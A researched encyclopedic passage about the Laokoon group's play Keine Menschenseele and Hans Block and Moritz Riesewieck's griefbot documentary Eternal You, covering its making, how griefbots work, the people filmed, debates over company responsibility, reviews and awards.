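In *Die spitzen Speere der Gruppe ‚Laokoon‘*, a review for a Viennese journal, Kaufmann (2022) describes how *Keine Menschenseele* begins in darkness, with scraps of speech flying around the audience. Lights then reveal actors in steel cabins, and the voices are joined to bodies they no longer fit. One of the copies of the dead, Peter, is a young entrepreneur who prepared the stored data for the others. Kaufmann traces him to Faber, the nineteenth-century inventor of a speaking machine called the Euphonia. Another, Luziwuzi, has the nickname of a Habsburg archduke and wants to influence present-day politics from beyond the grave. Someone has fed his copy classical German literature, but his marriage proposal is still far too crude and fails.

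The plot centres on Ella, a former climate activist, whose copy decides to die. She seems to regret leading other activists to their deaths in a hunger strike without water. This remorse, which nobody programmed, delights Peter. Kaufmann doubts that a conscience could develop from chat messages, and prefers the scenes in which the copies' ways of speaking clash and the dialogue becomes comic.

Laokoon used real speech synthesis in the performance, and the Burgtheater lists Elisabeth Orth and Michael Heltau, two veteran members of the company, among those who provided voices for *Keine Menschenseele*. The theatre says that the play draws on true stories, but it describes the people behind them only in general terms, as those who hope to talk to the dead, those haunted by the voices of the dead, and those preparing their own digital immortality. Block and Riesewieck had met such people for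 their book. The archduke's presence in the play suggests that the group reworked the material freely.

Kaufmann credits the idea, text and realisation to Terrasse, Riesewieck and Block together, so the play has no separate director to name.

### From "Eternal Me" to "Eternal You"

The film began with a website that Block and Riesewieck found in 2018, four years before the play. The site, presumably that of Eternime, the start-up with the waiting list in their book, invited visitors to become virtually immortal. Its founder, a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told them that about 30,000 people had signed up. Riesewieck said in Science & Film's *Reanimating the Dead* (2024) that he and Block could not check the number. Many of those waiting were dying or grieving, and the founder had no product.

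The directors first planned to follow one person who hoped to live on after death, and called the film "Eternal Me". They spent months filming a young man with a rare brain infection, whose doctors had given him only a few months to live. He had ordered an avatar of himself, and they planned to film his family meeting it after he died. Then his health stabilised, he no longer needed the avatar, and he left the project, Block recalled in The Berliner's *Eternal You*. In Moveable Fest's *Sundance 2024 Interview* (2024), Block said they dropped the single story because the person they had followed for several years was not strong enough to carry a whole film, though he may have meant someone other than the young man.

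By then the directors had also noticed that most customers wanted a copy of someone they had lost rather than of themselves, so "Me" in the film's title became "You".

The technology was also late, and for years the start-ups announced more than their products could do, until language models such as GPT made convincing conversation possible. Much of the film dates from 2023. Block was glad they had waited, and said in Business Doc Europe's *Sundance World Cinema Doc Comp* that the film would not have been as good two years earlier. Two editing teams then spent more than half a year on hundreds of hours of material, testing ways to combine the users, the makers and outside experts.

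Block and Riesewieck wrote the 87-minute film together and shared the directing equally. Block told Business Doc Europe that their policy was "to do everything together", from the interviews to the editing. They separated only when two shoots had to happen at once.

### How a griefbot finds its words

A text griefbot starts with a large language model, trained on an enormous body of writing to predict which words are likely to follow others. The company then adds material about the dead person, such as messages or a description, to steer the model towards their vocabulary and the facts of their life. Riesewieck explained to Wilkinson (2024), in *Ghosts in the machine*, that many replies therefore fit the person, and that users are not simply fooling themselves.

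A voicebot needs some further steps, which the glossary in the film's German press kit, *Eternal You* (2024), sets out:

1. Speech recognition turns the user's spoken question into text.
2. The language model interprets the question and writes an answer.
3. A synthetic copy of the dead person's voice reads the answer aloud, usually within a fraction of a second.

A few minutes of recordings are enough to copy a voice. The speaker normally has to agree, but some start-ups copy the voices of dead people who never gave permission.

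The personal material is tiny compared with everything else the model has learned. When a question goes beyond that material, the program still produces a plausible answer, and the user cannot easily tell which parts come from the dead person's life. Sara M. Watson, a technology critic who appears in the film, objects that clicks, searches and locations give only "a very limited understanding of who we are".

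Stephenie Oney commissioned a voicebot of her late father, Bill, so that his descendants could still talk to him and learn from him. Bill recorded some of its answers while he was alive, but the rest are synthetic and were made after his death, so a great-grandchild may take advice from it that Bill never gave. Bill's sister Patricia admires the technology but does not want to be involved, because she thinks people should not play God.

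### Christi Angel and Joshua Barbeau

Christi Angel never had the chance to say goodbye to Cameroun, her first love. "I wanted to see if he was okay," she says in Sundance Institute's *Eternal You* (2024), the festival's description of the film. She hoped to hear that he was doing well in heaven, according to the synopsis in *Eternal You* (2024) by beetz brothers, the film's production company. She turned to Project December, a platform where customers exchange typed messages with a simulation of a dead person, and the simulation of Cameroun told her that it was in hell.

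Wilkinson was astonished that nobody had tested the program well enough to prevent such a reply. A filter could have blocked it, but would not have solved the underlying problem, which was that the program had no information about Cameroun's fate. A reply that he was at peace would have comforted Angel, but it would have been equally invented.

Joshua Barbeau used the same platform to talk to a simulation of Jessica, his late girlfriend. For months he hardly left the house and wrote to the simulation day and night about his everyday life. He does not understand why other people see this as a problem, and feels that they treat his way of staying in touch with the dead as an illness.

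Barbeau's case is the film's best example of possible dependence, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who withdraws from the world to talk to a chatbot may be doing so because of the chatbot, or may have already withdrawn out of grief and found some company there. Barbeau's own view deserves weight, although someone who had become dependent might well say the same.

### Jang Ji-sung and the overwritten dreams

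Jang Ji-sung, the South Korean mother who met a virtual reality simulation of her daughter on television, had already appeared in Block and Riesewieck's book. The film adds what she wanted from the meeting and how she judged it afterwards.

Jang's last conversation with Nayeon had been an argument. The girl was pushing other beds around in the hospital, and Jang told her to stop. After Nayeon's death, Jang felt guilty and had nightmares. She agreed to take part in *Meeting You*, a programme that Kim Jong-woo produced for the broadcaster MBC, because she wanted to see her daughter once more and have a better last conversation. Hyunsuk Lee, whose company built the simulation, hoped Jang would feel that she was touching the child as well as seeing and hearing her.

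The broadcast caused outrage, and many viewers thought nobody should put a grieving mother through such an experiment. Block and Riesewieck were sceptical too. Riesewieck told Wilkinson that Jang could have used their interview to say the experiment had harmed her, but she said it had helped on the whole.

According to the *Eternal You* press kit, the experience helped Jang get over her nightmares. Riesewieck also reported that the virtual Nayeon had replaced the real one in her dreams, which he saw as a symbol of a "subtle danger". The two accounts probably describe the same change. If the simulation ended the nightmares by taking their place, Jang lost some of her own images of her daughter, and she seems to have thought the relief was worth that loss.

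A television team prepared a single meeting for her, with a beginning and an end, whereas Barbeau could return to Project December whenever he liked. Her relief is therefore weak evidence that a griefbot on someone's phone would help.

### Who is responsible

The game developer Jason Rohrer created Project December, which he regards as an interesting test of how lifelike a copy can be. He says in the film that it is not his job to keep reminding customers that they are talking to an illusion. Justin Harrison founded You, Only Virtual after his mother died, and gave up his marriage, his house and his car for the company. He argues that his bots merely reflect the personality that the algorithms found in the data, so he does not accept responsibility if they hurt someone.

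Their defence has some force. Angel and Barbeau were adults who knew they were using a computer program, and a simulation that interrupted itself with warnings would be useless to someone who wanted to say a last goodbye. Rohrer turned down the directors' offer to see the film in advance, came to the premiere and happily defended his position to the audience.

Block granted to Wilkinson that it was "somehow a fair point, maybe" for people with this outlook to say that they only provide a tool. In the same answer, he appears to go on to call the attitude "deeply cynical" and to say that Rohrer likes the spooky side of his program and tuned it that way, which makes him responsible if it deceives people or draws them into a conversation they can no longer control. This is the best argument against Rohrer in particular. It would not apply to a company that had tried hard to avoid frightening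 its customers.

The answer also borrows a comparison from Carl Öhman, a researcher on the digital afterlife industry who appears in the film. He says nobody may sell a self-driving car without making sure that it does not kill people. In Cineuropa's *Hans Block, Moritz Riesewieck • Directors of Eternal You* (2024), Block similarly called it dangerous that powerful people bring products to market without rigorous testing. But the harm a griefbot does is harder to recognise than a crash, because it depends on who is using the bot and why. To test one properly, a company would need grieving volunteers, and the directors already describe the industry as an open-heart experiment on the bereaved.

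Block told Cineuropa that griefbot services need "the right framework". He hoped the film would reach politicians, as he believes *The Cleaners* did, but in these interviews he did not say what rules he wanted or who should enforce them. He and Riesewieck had been more specific about social media, for which they proposed parliaments.

### What Block thinks of the users

Block is less critical of the customers. He and Riesewieck sometimes sat behind people as they tried a griefbot and saw nothing remarkable in its replies, yet the users felt a deep connection. Block concluded that people attribute life to an object because they want to see a human being in it, and even find meaning in its mistakes.

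As in the book, Block attributes the demand for AI copies of the dead to the decline of religion, which he and Riesewieck both call "transcendental homelessness", a phrase from the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. Angel complicates this explanation because she believed in heaven and used the service to ask about it.

Block started out "super skeptical" and could not imagine using such a service, but he told Science & Film that he had become "a bit more open to it" during filming. He told Cineuropa that he and Riesewieck might one day be in the same position as the people they had met.

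Riesewieck gives the sharpest warning about dependence. He does not object to trying a simulated conversation, but thinks each one raises new questions, so users want to continue and may leave their real social lives behind. He was also surprised that people who understood the technology, including some who worked in the field, could forget that they were not talking to a person. This is the main difficulty for Rohrer's defence, which relies on customers remembering that they are talking to a machine.

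Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, warns in the film that the technology is an experiment on the most intimate parts of life. Öhman fears that companies will make the bereaved feel guilty about cancelling, and imagines the simulation of a dead child begging its mother not to let it die again. None of the three main users in the film describes such pressure, but a company that charged by the month would have a reason to apply it.

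Block offered a more speculative theory about the makers. He told Wilkinson that he and Riesewieck had looked hard for female founders and found almost none. He said the makers were "all white men" and might be compensating for being unable to give birth, but added that he did not know. The theory is weak because, as Block himself pointed out, men founded most technology companies. The description "all white men" also does not fit everyone in the film, since Lee and Kim made Nayeon's simulation in Seoul. Block also observed that many founders had recently lost a mother or a wife, which explains more and matches Harrison's story.

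In January 2024 Block told Science & Film that there were no studies of how talking to AI copies of the dead affects the living. His film could not provide that evidence, because it shows a few people who were willing to grieve on camera, and the directors chose them partly for their strong stories.

### Reviews and awards

*Eternal You* premiered on 20 January 2024 in the World Cinema Documentary Competition at Sundance (Ornelas, 2024, *“Eternal You” Begs the Question on AI*). It opened in German cinemas on 20 June.

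In *Eternal You Documentary Film Review*, on RogerEbert.com, a critic whose late parents never saw their child's career or family called the film "deeply creepy" and recognised the longing behind it. Business Doc Europe found it absorbing, deeply moving and at times "pretty spooky". *Eternal You and the ethics of using AI*, an essay in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, took up the religious theme and argued that people increasingly bring to AI the questions and longings that religion used to answer.

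Accounts differed more on whether the film takes sides. MovieJawn's *ETERNAL YOU presents an ethical debate about the inevitability of death* (2024) praised it for presenting both positions "without much bias". Solís, in *Sundance film 'Eternal You' examines AI, death and intensity of human grief*, wrote more cautiously that it "aims for impartiality". BFI's *Eternal You* describes the film as an exploration of "corporate exploitation".

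Block and Riesewieck say in the press kit that they intended the film as neither a general warning about AI nor a celebration of it. But Block told Cineuropa that the film is explicit that refusing responsibility is wrong. The film's treatment of the users is therefore fairly open-minded, but its treatment of the companies is much less so.

BFI's review also mentions the musician Laurie Anderson, a well-known user who is not in the film. In 2021 she spoke about her conversations with an AI version of her late husband, Lou Reed, and she was still having them when the film came out.

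By February 2025 the film had won three notable awards:

| Award | Category |
|---|---|
| Global Science Film Festival, Zurich | Best direction |
| Bavarian Film Prize | Best documentary |
| Cinema for Peace Dove 2025 | Global Health, Technology, and Human Enhancement |

LEONINE Studios, the group that includes the production company, lists all three in its 2025 announcement, *ETERNAL YOU by Hans Block & Moritz Riesewieck*. German Documentaries' film catalogue entry, *Eternal You*, confirms the first two. According to beetz brothers, the producers announced the Dove on 17 February 2025. LEONINE also lists a Scienceville Award for best documentary.

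### Talks, teaching and Becoming Data

Since the film, Block has given at least one talk under his own name. *When artificial intelligence replaces us*, a page on Berlin's tourism website, visitBerlin, announces an evening in German about a world in which AI replaces actors, imitates identities and keeps the dead present. The replacement of actors is a new subject in his work and concerns his own profession. visitBerlin showed the listing with calendars for June 2025 and January 2026 but gave no venue and marked no day, so it is unclear when and how often he spoke.

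Block is also a trainer for ESoDoc, a programme for documentary makers. The programme's undated biography of him, *Hans Block*, calls *Eternal You* his most recent film and mentions no other in development.

Laokoon's next announced stage work, *Becoming Data*, is about the digital traces of five babies and is due to open in the Therese-Giehse-Halle of the Münchner Kammerspiele in summer 2027. Its premise is that a child now has two bodies, one biological and one made of data, and that the data body begins to form during pregnancy, when the parents type their worries into Google or ask ChatGPT for advice. The AI system on stage is meant to portray the babies and predict their futures.

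The plan extends *Made to Measure*, in which a woman donated her own search history and could later tell the group what it had got right. The babies have not consented, and most of their data will be about their parents' fears. The audience will have to wait years to check the predictions.

The Kammerspiele is producing the work with Theater am Werk, in cooperation with the Festival Theaterformen and the Schauspielhaus Wien. The Kammerspiele names three makers, and Block is not one of them, though visitBerlin still described him as a member of Laokoon in its listing for January 2026.
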